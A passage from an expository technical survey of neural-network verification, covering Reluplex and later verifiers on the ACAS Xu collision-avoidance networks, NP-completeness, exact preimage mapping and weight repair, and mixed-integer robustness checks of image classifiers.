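| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 as the matching input. The search worked backwards from the output to the input without splitting on a neuron.

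If the query had limited x to at most 0.4, the answer would have been UNSAT. Then b₁ would lie between 0 and 0.4 and b₂ between −0.4 and 0, so the first neuron would be on, the second would be off, and y could not exceed 0.4, which is below the required 0.5. Reluplex derives bounds like these throughout the search. Once the bounds rule out one of a neuron's two states, its ReLU becomes a linear equation. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to fix all the others as on or off.

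Contradictory bounds also show which splits caused the conflict. If the search is eight splits deep and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once, without trying their other branches.

Reluplex is complete because neuron splitting always ends. It is also sound in exact arithmetic, but its implementation uses floating-point numbers for speed, so rounding can make its answers wrong.

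### What it proved in 2017

The table summarises the results for all ten properties. The times are totals over all the networks that Reluplex finished.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
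| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not best | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: "clear of conflict" is not best | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" is best | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" is best | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: neither strong turn is best | 1 | Timed out | – |
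| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" is best | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" is best | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" is best | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Katz and colleagues left three networks out of properties 3 and 4. These networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation, when a turn may not be needed yet. On the other 42 networks, "clear of conflict" never has the best score in either region. The proofs took an average of 11 minutes per network for property 3 and 5 minutes for property 4.

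The search avoided almost all of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations. For property 3, it needed about 1,240 splits per network, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22. The longest chain, on property 8, reached only 69 of the 300 neurons.

Proof time also depends heavily on the size of the region. Katz and colleagues took five arbitrary input points for one of the networks and asked whether the best advisory stays the same when each input value may change by up to δ. For one of the five points, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

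Five existing general-purpose solvers also attempted eight simpler queries, with a limit of four hours each. Each query was to find an input that made one score reach a given value, and such an input always existed. CVC4 and Z3, which are SMT solvers (programs that combine logic with arithmetic), solved none. Two other SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat, solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on every query that required splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. This is good evidence that treating ReLUs directly helps to find matching inputs. The test does not compare the solvers on UNSAT queries, which require a proof that no matching input exists.

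### When "clear of conflict" scores worst

Katz and colleagues tested property 2 only on the 36 networks used when the previous advisory was a turn. For 35 of them, Reluplex reported an input where "clear of conflict" had the worst score, although the intruder was distant and much slower. Wang and colleagues later found that the counterexamples for two networks, N₄,₂ and N₅,₃, came from rounding errors and that neither network violates the property. The count of 35 is therefore probably too high, but most of the violations still stand.

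Katz and colleagues eventually decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even if the intruder is far away.

This accounts for only part of the result. If the previous advisory was "weak left", the bias explains why "weak left" scores better than "clear of conflict", but not why the other three turns do too, including both turns to the right. In practice, whether "clear of conflict" ranks second or fifth may not matter, because the aircraft follows only the best advisory.

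The network's behaviour changes when a turn scores best. Property 2 is a weak requirement because it holds wherever "clear of conflict" is best and in many other cases too. So at each real violation, the network advises a turn (or, in a tie, scores one at least as well) even though the intruder is distant and slow.

Such a turn is not necessarily a mistake. Property 2 places no limits on the two angles, so its region includes an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. At the highest speeds allowed, the two aircraft would cover 55,948 feet in about 44 seconds. An early turn could be sensible in that situation, even though "distant and significantly slower" sounds harmless.

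Property 8 is more careful because it allows for the previous advisory, accepting either "clear of conflict" or a repeat of "weak left". Reluplex found a violation of this property too, and Katz and colleagues compared the network's advice with the lookup table. The two differed, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and they planned to retrain the network. They cite no such comparison for property 2, so it is unclear whether the networks reproduced the table's advice or departed from it.

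Revising a requirement after seeing a counterexample is a normal part of writing specifications, and learning that a requirement was too strict is useful. But if engineers drop a requirement whenever a network violates it, the requirement no longer tests anything. An independent standard, such as the table, gives them a reason to change either the requirement or the network.

### Why the query is NP-complete

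Katz and colleagues also proved that the existence query is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer is easy to check by running the network once on the matching input, and that the query is at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers are easy to check. They proved this hardness by translating 3-SAT, a problem already known to be this hard, into a question about a network.

A 3-SAT problem is a logical formula made of clauses, each with three terms, such as

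(p or q or not r) and (not p or not q or r).

The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not r" becomes 1 − r. Each clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (sum of its three terms)).

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU keeps the value at 1 even when two or three terms are true. The sum of the clause values is the number of true clauses, so a formula with n clauses is satisfied when the sum is n. With p = 1, q = 0 and r = 0, both clauses above have the value 1 and the sum is 2. With p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, the first clause has the value 0 and the sum is 1.

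The input region is a box, however, so the inputs can also be fractions. If every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as true, whatever the formula. The network therefore needs a way to exclude fractions. The published proof uses the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), with a small ε, and requires its value to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not work, because every x from 0 to 1 meets the requirement, including 0.5. But the proof is easy to repair with

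t(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1),

which equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above it. Between 0 and 1, it is zero only at the two ends.

We can now write the whole problem as a comparison of two outputs. Let f₁ be the sum of the clause values minus the sum of t over all the inputs, and let f₂ be the constant n. Then f₁ never exceeds n, and it equals n only when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So f₁ ≥ f₂ somewhere in the box if and only if the formula can be satisfied. Deciding whether one output ever reaches another is therefore NP-complete, even for a network with two outputs and a single hidden layer.

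Therefore, no algorithm can answer all such queries in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But queries about a particular network may be much easier than the hardest ones. The networks in the proof have one input for every logical variable, whereas the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. For a fixed number of inputs and one hidden layer, the number of linear pieces grows polynomially with the number of neurons, so even checking every piece takes polynomial time.

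Competition results show how much the difficulty varies. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, translated into networks in much the same way. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100, with an average limit of about 100 seconds per formula. Another verifier, nnenum, solved only 31 of them but solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries in the same competition.

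A SAT answer is also easier to check than an UNSAT answer, because a matching input is short and proves it. No known kind of certificate for UNSAT is always short, so a proof that one output exceeds the others everywhere can be very long.

### From days to seconds

In 2018, Wang and colleagues ran their interval-based verifier ReluVal on the same ten properties. If its bounds are too loose, ReluVal tests the point in the middle of the input box for a violation and then cuts the box in two. In their example with 2x + 3y and x + y, plain intervals give an upper bound of 22. Cutting the range of y at 3 lowers the bound to 16 in one half and 20 in the other, which proves the output never exceeds 20.

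ReluVal also checks whether the output can only rise, or only fall, as one of the inputs increases. If so, it needs to examine only the two ends of that input's range. Because the boxes are independent, it can process many of them in parallel, which is hard to do with Reluplex.

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the gain varied widely by property. The time fell from 61 hours to 47 seconds on property 6, from almost 4 hours to 7 minutes on property 4, and from 10 hours to 5 on property 3. On property 2 it hardly changed, going from 34 hours to 33. Most of the property 2 queries have counterexamples, and testing only the middle of each box may be a slow way to find them. ReluVal also finished properties 1 and 7, which Reluplex had not. Property 1 took about four hours for all 45 networks.

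ReluVal also outperformed a well-known gradient-based attack on 40 ACAS Xu queries known to have counterexamples. The attack found counterexamples for 24 of them when it started from 50 random inputs, and for only 6 when it started from 10. ReluVal found counterexamples for all 40. It could also narrow down where the violations were. In one test, network N₄,₁ was supposed to advise "strong right" at every distance from 400 to 10,000 feet, with the other inputs fixed. ReluVal found no violations up to 6,402 feet and violations beyond that.

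Later verifiers combine tighter linear bounds with splitting, and many run on graphics processors. They also discard parts of the input region more effectively. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to the verifier α,β-CROWN that removes the part of a box already known to contain no matching input, even when the rest of the box is undecided, and then tightens the bounds for what is left.

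The ACAS Xu benchmark in the 2026 competition tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 queries with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all of them, finding that the property held in 139 queries and was violated in 47. The solved queries include property 7 and the four cases of property 1 on which Reluplex had run out of time. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

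Most of these answers took far less than 116 seconds. Judging by their order and results, the first 45 queries in the published list appear to be property 1 on the 45 networks. PyRAT proved each of them in one to three seconds, excluding startup time. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 it finished. The next queries appear to be the start of property 2, where α,β-CROWN found six counterexamples in less than half a second each.

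Faster hardware is only part of the explanation, since nnenum solved its 183 queries without a graphics processor (it also gave one wrong answer). A deliberately basic entry named SuperSimple shows how many queries attacks and bounds can settle without splitting. It searches for a counterexample by following the gradient, and if that fails, it computes linear bounds once for the whole region. It found 38 of the 47 violations and proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. The other 85 proofs required additional techniques, such as splitting.

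Whether a query gets an answer can still depend on the verifier. In CAISAR's example for property 3, nnenum proved the property for both N₁,₁ and N₂,₇ within a ten-minute limit. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, proved it for N₂,₇ but ran out of time on N₁,₁.

The ACAS Xu networks are also unusually well suited to splitting the input region because they have only five inputs, so halving every range once produces only 32 boxes. Fast results on these networks are therefore weak evidence of how fast the same verifiers would be on networks with many inputs. Even with five inputs, queries can be harder than the original ones. The 2026 competition included a benchmark made with ReluSplitter, a tool that adds neurons that can switch between on and off to a network without changing its outputs. Some of the benchmark's 120 queries come from ACAS Xu and the rest from image classifiers. α,β-CROWN and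 Vibecheck solved all 120, while PyRAT, which had solved every original ACAS Xu query, solved 94.

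## Aircraft collision avoidance: an exact map of which advisory wins

When a solver finds a violation, it returns a single input. For property 2, that input was an encounter in which "clear of conflict" had the worst score. To learn whether the same thing happens across most of the region or only a small part of it, an engineer needs the whole preimage, meaning every input with that result. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed the exact decision regions of all five advisories for an ACAS Xu network by varying two of its five inputs and fixing the other three.

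### Cutting a slice into polygons

Their program, SyReNN, fixes the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Only the intruder's position, its distance and angle from the ownship, can change. The remaining inputs form a flat slice of the five-dimensional input space, and SyReNN divides this slice into the network's linear pieces as follows:

1. Start with one polygon, the whole slice, stored as a list of its corners in order.
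2. Apply the weights and biases of the next layer. On each polygon, every neuron's sum is now an affine function of the input.
3. If a neuron's sum is positive at one corner of a polygon and negative at another, cut the polygon along the line where the sum is zero. Repeat until no neuron changes sign inside any polygon.
4. Set the sums of the "off" neurons to zero and return to step 2 for the next layer.

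Checking the corners is enough because every sum is affine on the polygon. The corners also determine where to cut. If the sum is s at corner V and t at the next corner W, with opposite signs, it is zero at

V + s/(s − t) · (W − V).

The line crosses the edge of a convex polygon at two such points, which become corners of both halves.

In the three-neuron network from earlier, the first neuron's sum is −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. It equals −0.5 at the corner (1, 1) of the square and 1.5 at (−1, 1), so the cut begins a quarter of the way along the edge between them, at (0.5, 1). The cut ends at (−1, −0.5) and splits the square into a triangle and a pentagon. The second neuron cuts both of these, and the third cuts three of the resulting four polygons, which gives the seven pieces found by hand.

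Once SyReNN has processed every layer, it keeps the part of each polygon where one advisory's score beats the other four, as in the three-neuron example. The union of these parts is that advisory's exact decision region in the slice.

### Eight slices of one network

Sotoudeh and Thakur mapped eight slices, combining four relative headings with a slow and a fast pair of speeds. Each slice contained between 30,769 and 38,965 linear pieces and took 10 to 13 seconds to map on 16 processor cores.

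For comparison, Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried DeepPoly, a relaxation that gives each score a lower and an upper affine bound over a box. They divided each slice into equal boxes, bounded the scores on each one and kept the inputs where the bounds appeared to settle which advisory wins. This took 8 to 10 seconds per slice with 625 boxes and 127.5 to 152.5 seconds with 10,000, and even then the maps were incomplete. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepPoly, because its designers intended it for yes-or-no questions about small regions with many inputs.

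The published rule for keeping an input can also accept inputs that fail the condition. It checks only that the condition holds for the scores' lower bounds and for their upper bounds. Suppose the first score must be higher, and it lies between 1 and 5 while the second lies between 0 and 4. The rule accepts the input, but the true scores could be 1 and 4. Comparing the first score's lower bound with the second's upper bound would be safe, but it would accept fewer inputs. Bounding the difference between the scores directly would avoid the problem.

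### Odd advisories, and a repair with five weights

Most of the advice on the maps looked reasonable. The network advised "clear of conflict" when the intruder was far away, for example, and "strong right" when it was close on the left. But the maps also showed three oddities:

- small pockets of "strong left" and "strong right" inside areas of weak turns
- a band of "weak left" behind and to the left of the ownship, where that turn would bring it closer to the intruder
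- a lopsided main boundary between "strong left" and "strong right".

A map makes it easy to see oddities that would be hard to anticipate in a written property. The maps alone don't show whether the network copied these oddities from the original lookup table.

Sotoudeh and Thakur then tried to remove each oddity by changing a few weights. Ordinary retraining adjusts a network at finitely many inputs and guarantees nothing about its behavior between them. Changing a weight can also move the boundaries between the linear pieces, which would make the existing map useless. To keep the boundaries fixed, they gave the network two copies of its weights. The first copy stays fixed and determines which neurons are on, while the second computes the values that pass through those neurons. Changing the second copy alters the affine functions on the pieces without moving the pieces themselves.

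A requirement such as "weak right wins throughout this area" then holds everywhere if it holds at the corners of every piece in the area. This turns a condition on infinitely many inputs into a finite list of corner conditions, often well over 30,000 of them.

If only one weight changes, by an amount δ, every score at a given corner changes in proportion to δ. A margin there might become −0.2 + 0.5δ, which is positive when δ is above 0.4. Each corner condition therefore allows a range of values for δ, and a program can sort the ends of these ranges to find the value that satisfies the most conditions. It does this for every weight in a layer, makes the best single change, and repeats. Each change took between 5 and 24 seconds on average, depending on the repair.

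The table shows the share of corner conditions that the network met before and after the repairs. In the second slice, which the repairs did not target, both aircraft fly 50 kilometres per hour faster.

| Repair | Target slice, before | Target slice, after | Faster slice, before | Faster slice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pockets | 99.6% | 99.994% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Remove the band | 99.6% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
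| Straighten the main boundary | 88.5% | 97.0% | 88.9% | 95.6% |

Changing five weights removed nearly all of the pockets and the band. The percentages are shares of corner conditions met, not measures of area or danger. The network already met 99.6% of the conditions when it was still advising turns towards the intruder.

The improvement on the faster slice is encouraging but limited evidence that the repairs carry over. The two slices are close together, since an extra 50 kilometres per hour is about 46 feet per second and the speeds in these networks go up to 1,200. Even with that small difference, straightening the main boundary had a side effect on the faster slice, creating a small area of "strong right" where the network had previously advised "weak left".

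A repaired network may also no longer be an ordinary ReLU network. Two of the repairs changed weights in a hidden layer. After such a change, the second copy's sum for a neuron can be nonzero where the first copy switches that neuron on, so the scores can jump there. Any property proved for the original weights, such as property 3, would need a new proof.

### Working backwards from the scores

SyReNN starts from the inputs, whereas Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, work back from the decision. They construct its exact preimage, the set of all inputs that produce it, and describe this as a generalisation of verification. One preimage can answer many queries. For example, "clear of conflict" never wins in a region exactly when its preimage does not overlap that region, and one can check other regions without analysing the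 network again.

For ReLU networks, such a preimage always has a finite description. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) recalls an old result that if the condition on the outputs is a set of linear inequalities, the preimage is a finite union of sets, each also defined by linear inequalities.

The backward calculation goes through one layer at a time. In the three-neuron network, y₁ is at least as high as y₂ when

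h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃ ≥ 1.

For each pattern of on and off, we replace every h with its sum or with zero and add the inequalities that put the neurons in those states. The pattern with all three neurons off drops out immediately because it would require 0 ≥ 1. The pattern with h₁ and h₂ on and h₃ off is also impossible, but only the inequalities on the inputs rule it out. If we work forwards instead, we never create that impossible pattern, but we carry the all-off piece to the end before finding that y₁ cannot win there.

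Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022), in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, use this kind of backward method and solve each system of inequalities separately. A layer with M neurons has 2^M systems, one for each combination of neurons that are on or off. They conclude that the exact method is impractical for large networks.

### Keeping the inputs in view with star sets

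Lists of corners work well in two dimensions but become unwieldy in more, because each extra input doubles the number of corners of a box. The path enumeration of Bak and colleagues, which splits a set of inputs at each undecided neuron, uses a different description called a star set. It is the set of all points

x = c + Gα,

where c is a fixed point, G is a matrix and α can be any point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities P. At the start, c is zero and G is the identity matrix, so α is simply the network's input. A layer's weights and biases change only c and G. Splitting on a neuron adds one inequality to P. Throughout the calculation, α continues to stand for the original input.

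This makes it easy to read off the preimage. Take the path through the three-neuron network on which h₁ and h₃ are on and h₂ is off. Besides the limits of the square, P then contains

α₂ − α₁ ≥ 0.5, α₁ ≤ 0 and α₂ ≥ 0,

and the margin on this path is 3α₂ − α₁ − 1.5. Adding the inequality 3α₂ − α₁ ≤ 1.5 to P gives every input on the path where y₂ is at least as high as y₁. If that is the failure an engineer is looking for, these are all the counterexamples on the path, and the union over all paths is the complete set.

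The verification toolbox NNV, which implemented the original method, and Bak's verifier nnenum both use star sets. To answer a yes-or-no query, a verifier can stop at the first path that contains a counterexample, so the order of the search matters. Bak and colleagues ran the 180 ACAS Xu queries for properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, with a limit of ten minutes each. Following one path to its end before starting the next solved about 120 queries, while advancing all paths together solved about 90. The gain came mainly from networks that violated a property. With further improvements, they solved all 180 within the limit on a laptop. Finding all counterexamples requires searching every path, so the order would save little time.

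### Walking from one piece to the next

A third approach explores the pieces by crossing from each one to its neighbours. Gaines and Bi start by running the network on any input and noting which neurons are on. This pattern gives one inequality per neuron, and together these describe the piece that contains the input. Most are redundant, so to find the ones that form the piece's walls, the algorithm loosens each inequality slightly and uses a linear program to check whether the piece would grow. Crossing a wall switches one neuron on or off and leads to a neighbouring piece, which the algorithm adds to a queue if it is new.

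In the three-neuron network, the piece where all neurons are on is a triangle with corners (0, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). It has two neighbours, one across the line where h₁ switches and one across the line for h₂. The line where h₃ switches, x₂ = 0, does not touch the triangle. Switching off h₃ alone would produce the impossible pattern.

A walk can stop early if the question is about only one rival output. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use this idea to explain why a network did not choose another output. They start with the inequalities that define the piece containing the input, add those that make the rival's score the highest, and check whether any point satisfies them all. If none does, they try the activation patterns that differ in one neuron, then in two, and so on. The explanation is the set of inequalities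 that separate the original piece from the first one where the rival can win.

This search can be quick when the rival wins nearby, but in the worst case it must check all 2ⁿ patterns for n neurons. In a network with 300 neurons, 300 patterns differ from a given one in one neuron, 44,850 in two and about 4.5 million in three. Most of them correspond to no piece, and a walk that crosses only real walls would avoid them. Switching the fewest neurons also doesn't guarantee the smallest change to the input, because pieces vary in size. Gaines and Bi add that a route between two pieces may have to cross a bent boundary more than once. The method therefore finds a place where the rival wins, but not necessarily the closest one, and it does not give the robustness radius.

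### How the pieces fit together

Gaines and Bi proved that a piece has, on average, at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however many neurons there are. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so its pieces average at most ten neighbours, even though each of the 300 neurons could form one of a piece's walls. The result holds for all weights except degenerate ones, which would almost never occur if the weights were chosen at random.

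The proof adds one neuron at a time. Suppose a network with d inputs has R pieces and W walls, with W ≤ dR. The new neuron's boundary splits b pieces in two, so R grows by b. The pieces divide the boundary into b parts, and each part is a new wall. The boundary also cuts some old walls in two, and these cuts are the walls between the b parts. Because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, the same theorem one dimension down limits the number of cuts to (d − 1)b. W therefore grows by at most b + (d − 1)b = db, so W ≤ dR still holds. Every wall separates two pieces, so the average number of neighbours is 2W/R, at most 2d.

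The three-neuron network has seven pieces and nine walls. Its pieces average 18/7, or about 2.6, neighbours, below the limit of four.

For a walk, this means the number of crossings to follow stays roughly proportional to the number of pieces, but it does not limit how many pieces there are. Gaines and Bi trained small networks on artificial data and listed every piece. The table gives the averages for networks with 16 neurons in each layer.

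| Hidden layers | Pieces with 4 inputs | Pieces with 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5.03 million |

In the largest of these networks, with 64 neurons and five inputs, each piece had 9.8 neighbours on average, and the two pieces furthest apart were separated by only about 71 crossings. Short routes exist, but a search starts without information about which one leads to a piece where a given output wins. For two larger networks with 128 neurons, trained on house prices and on features of small photographs, Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million pieces.

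### Why a full map is out of reach

SyReNN's two-dimensional slices of ACAS Xu had at most 38,965 pieces, but the complete five-dimensional map probably has far more. For networks with random weights, the expected number of pieces grows roughly as Nᵈ/d!, where N is the number of neurons and d the number of inputs. With 300 neurons, this gives 45,000 pieces for two inputs, not far above what SyReNN found, and about 20 billion for five. The ACAS Xu networks are trained, so the five-input figure is only a rough guide.

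Faster programs help up to a point. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists the pieces on many processor cores at once. It finds the pieces that the first layer creates, then divides each of these according to the second layer, and so on. Each first-layer piece can be divided independently, so separate cores can work on them without sharing a list of visited pieces. Hyperlyve also finds all the walls of a piece in one geometric computation, without solving a linear program for every neuron.

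On an ACAS Xu network with all five inputs varying, Hyperlyve listed 39,835 pieces in 8 seconds. An older program, RPM, took 350 seconds, and Gaines and Bi's program took 1,212 seconds. That is about as many pieces as in a single SyReNN slice, so the input box was probably a small part of the full range. The largest test was a spacecraft or aircraft control benchmark called Rejoin, with eight inputs and 512 neurons. Hyperlyve listed its 6.37 million pieces in under 16 minutes, while the other two programs timed out after an hour. At the speeds Hyperlyve reached on these two networks, listing 20 billion pieces would take five to seven weeks, and ACAS Xu has 45 networks.

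When a network has few pieces, listing them can be the fastest way to answer even a yes-or-no question. Yarbrough and colleagues wanted to prove that certain systems always return to a resting state, which required checking a condition throughout a region. For epidemic models with seven to ten variables, the networks had 24 hidden neurons and fewer than 200 pieces. Hyperlyve checked them piece by piece in just over 3 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which treated the region as a whole, reached the one-hour time limit.

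Even counting the pieces is #P-hard, and Yarbrough and colleagues describe it as #P-complete for networks with a single hidden layer. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, while NP problems involve only deciding whether a solution exists. A fast method for a #P-complete problem would also solve every NP problem, since a count of the solutions shows whether there are any.

This is consistent with the table above, because the table's simple formula for one hidden layer works only if the neurons' boundaries cross in a generic way. With 16 neurons and four inputs, the formula counts the ways to choose at most four of the 16 neurons, which is 2,517. It can fail for special weights, such as those of a network with one input for every point of a graph and one neuron, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ), for every line that joins two points. Each neuron's state depends on which of its two inputs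 is larger, so it gives the line a direction. A pattern of states is possible exactly when the directions never form a loop. With three points all joined, two of the eight patterns are impossible because they would need x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁ or the reverse, which leaves six pieces. Counting the loop-free ways to direct the lines of a graph is #P-complete.

Even with a fast way to count the pieces, a program producing the full map would still have to write out every one. If a hidden layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, generic weights make every pattern of active and inactive neurons possible. An image classifier with 784 pixels and just 50 neurons in its first layer can therefore have 2⁵⁰ pieces, about 10¹⁵, before the second layer divides them further. Restricting the map to the safe inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with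 Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) describes listing every region where a property holds as #P-hard and uses an approximation instead.

### What a slice leaves unexamined

Two-dimensional slices keep the number of pieces manageable. However, each of the eight maps fixes the relative heading and both aircraft's speeds, so together they cover 0% of the volume of the five-dimensional input region. A slice that shows "clear of conflict" winning where it should not is enough to refute a property, but finding no such area does not rule out a violation at a slightly different speed.

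Adding slices brings the fixed values closer together, but a violation could still lie between two neighbouring values. Ten values for each of the three fixed inputs would make 1,000 slices. At 12 seconds each, they would take over three hours for one network and about 150 hours for all 45.

Existence queries, by contrast, cover every heading and speed in the box but return at most one input. An engineer can combine the two methods by using a solver to find a violation, then mapping a slice through that input to see how far the violation extends in the slice's two directions. The slice need not follow the input axes, so it could also pass through three violations at once. After a repair, rerunning the original query on the full box would show whether the violation had disappeared or only moved off the slice.

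## Image classifiers: can another class overtake the right one near a given picture?

A picture has hundreds or thousands of pixels, far too many inputs to map a classifier's decisions exactly. Researchers usually start instead with a picture that the network labels correctly and ask whether the right class keeps the highest score for every picture that differs from it only slightly. If it does, the network is locally robust at that picture.

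Ordinary classifiers often fail this test. An attacker can change a picture so little that a person hardly notices, and the network confidently mislabels the result, which is called an adversarial example. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that several defences seemed to work until someone invented a new attack. A proof that the network labels every picture in the region correctly would also rule out attacks there that nobody has thought of yet.

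### One smallest margin for each rival

Let x⁰ be the original picture, c its correct class, and let every pixel have a brightness from 0 to 1. The input region C contains every picture x with

|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

The network is locally robust at x⁰ if f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every x in C and every class j other than the right class c. Checking this takes one minimisation problem for each j, to find the smallest margin f_c(x) − f_j(x) over C. The network is locally robust if all these minima are positive.

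A verifier can often rule out most rival classes with little computation. A rival can't come first if its score can never reach another class's lowest possible score. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues eliminated an average of 6.6 labels per picture this way. They encoded the highest score among the remaining rivals in a single problem and counted a picture as a failure only if a rival scored strictly higher than the right class.

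They then measured the adversarial error, the share of test pictures whose box contains at least one picture that the network mislabels. This includes test pictures that the network already mislabels, since every picture lies in its own box.

An invented classifier is useful for seeing how the methods work. It has two pixels, x and y, and one hidden neuron that can switch between on and off, h = ReLU(y − x). (The pixels also reach the last layer through two neurons that are always on.) Its three scores are

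A = 1.2
B = x + h
C = 0.7 − x + y − 2h.

Suppose A is the right class and the region is the whole square, with x and y from 0 to 1. Score B is just the larger of the two pixels, an example that comes from Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*. It never exceeds 1. Score C equals 0.7 minus the difference between the pixels, so it never exceeds 0.7. Class A therefore wins everywhere, by at least 0.2 over B and 0.5 over C. A verifier has to work this out from the two margins:

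A − B = 1.2 − x − h
A − C = 0.5 + x − y + 2h.

### An exact encoding with one yes-or-no variable per neuron

Mixed-integer linear programming finds the minimum of a linear function subject to linear inequalities, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU fits this format if we add a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Let s be the neuron's sum, and suppose we know that it lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then h = ReLU(s) is equivalent to four inequalities:

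h ≥ 0
h ≥ s
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ s − l(1 − a).

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ s − l, which always holds because s is at least l. With a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal s, the first requires s ≥ 0, and the third always holds because s is at most u. In the invented classifier, l is −1 and u is 1. The minimum of A − B is 0.2 whether a is 0 or 1, so B never overtakes A.

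The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, but tight limits make it much faster to solve. If the limits show that s can't change sign, the neuron is linear and needs no yes-or-no variable. For the remaining neurons, tight limits reduce the error in the solver's first step, which lets a take any value from 0 to 1 and so allows h to be as large as u(s − l)/(u − l). At s = 0, where the true value of h is 0, this bound is 0.5 if the limits are −1 and 1, but 50 if they are −100 and 100.

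Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits in stages, starting with interval arithmetic and solving linear programs only for the neurons whose sign was still undecided. Their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per picture on one digit classifier. Using linear programs from the start raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the limits for all possible pictures, instead of only those in the small box, raised it to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation. The largest increase, to 4,598 seconds, came from replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, as several earlier programs did.

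### What the exact answers showed in 2017

The table gives results for classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Each network was trained to be robust at the ε shown. The attack is projected gradient descent, a step-by-step search. The upper limit counts both the failures the verifier found and the pictures it could not settle in 20 minutes.

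| Pictures and ε | Ordinary test error | Failures found by the attack | Failures found by the verifier | Upper limit | Previous upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Digits, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Digits, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
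| Photographs, 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% | 53.59% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 78.52% |

For the four digit networks, the two limits agree, so the question is settled for all 10,000 test pictures. This was the first time anyone had determined a digit classifier's exact adversarial error at ε = 0.1. The attack missed only 27 pictures at ε = 0.1, but it missed 976 at ε = 0.4, so relying on attacks alone would have made the ε = 0.4 network look much more robust than it was.

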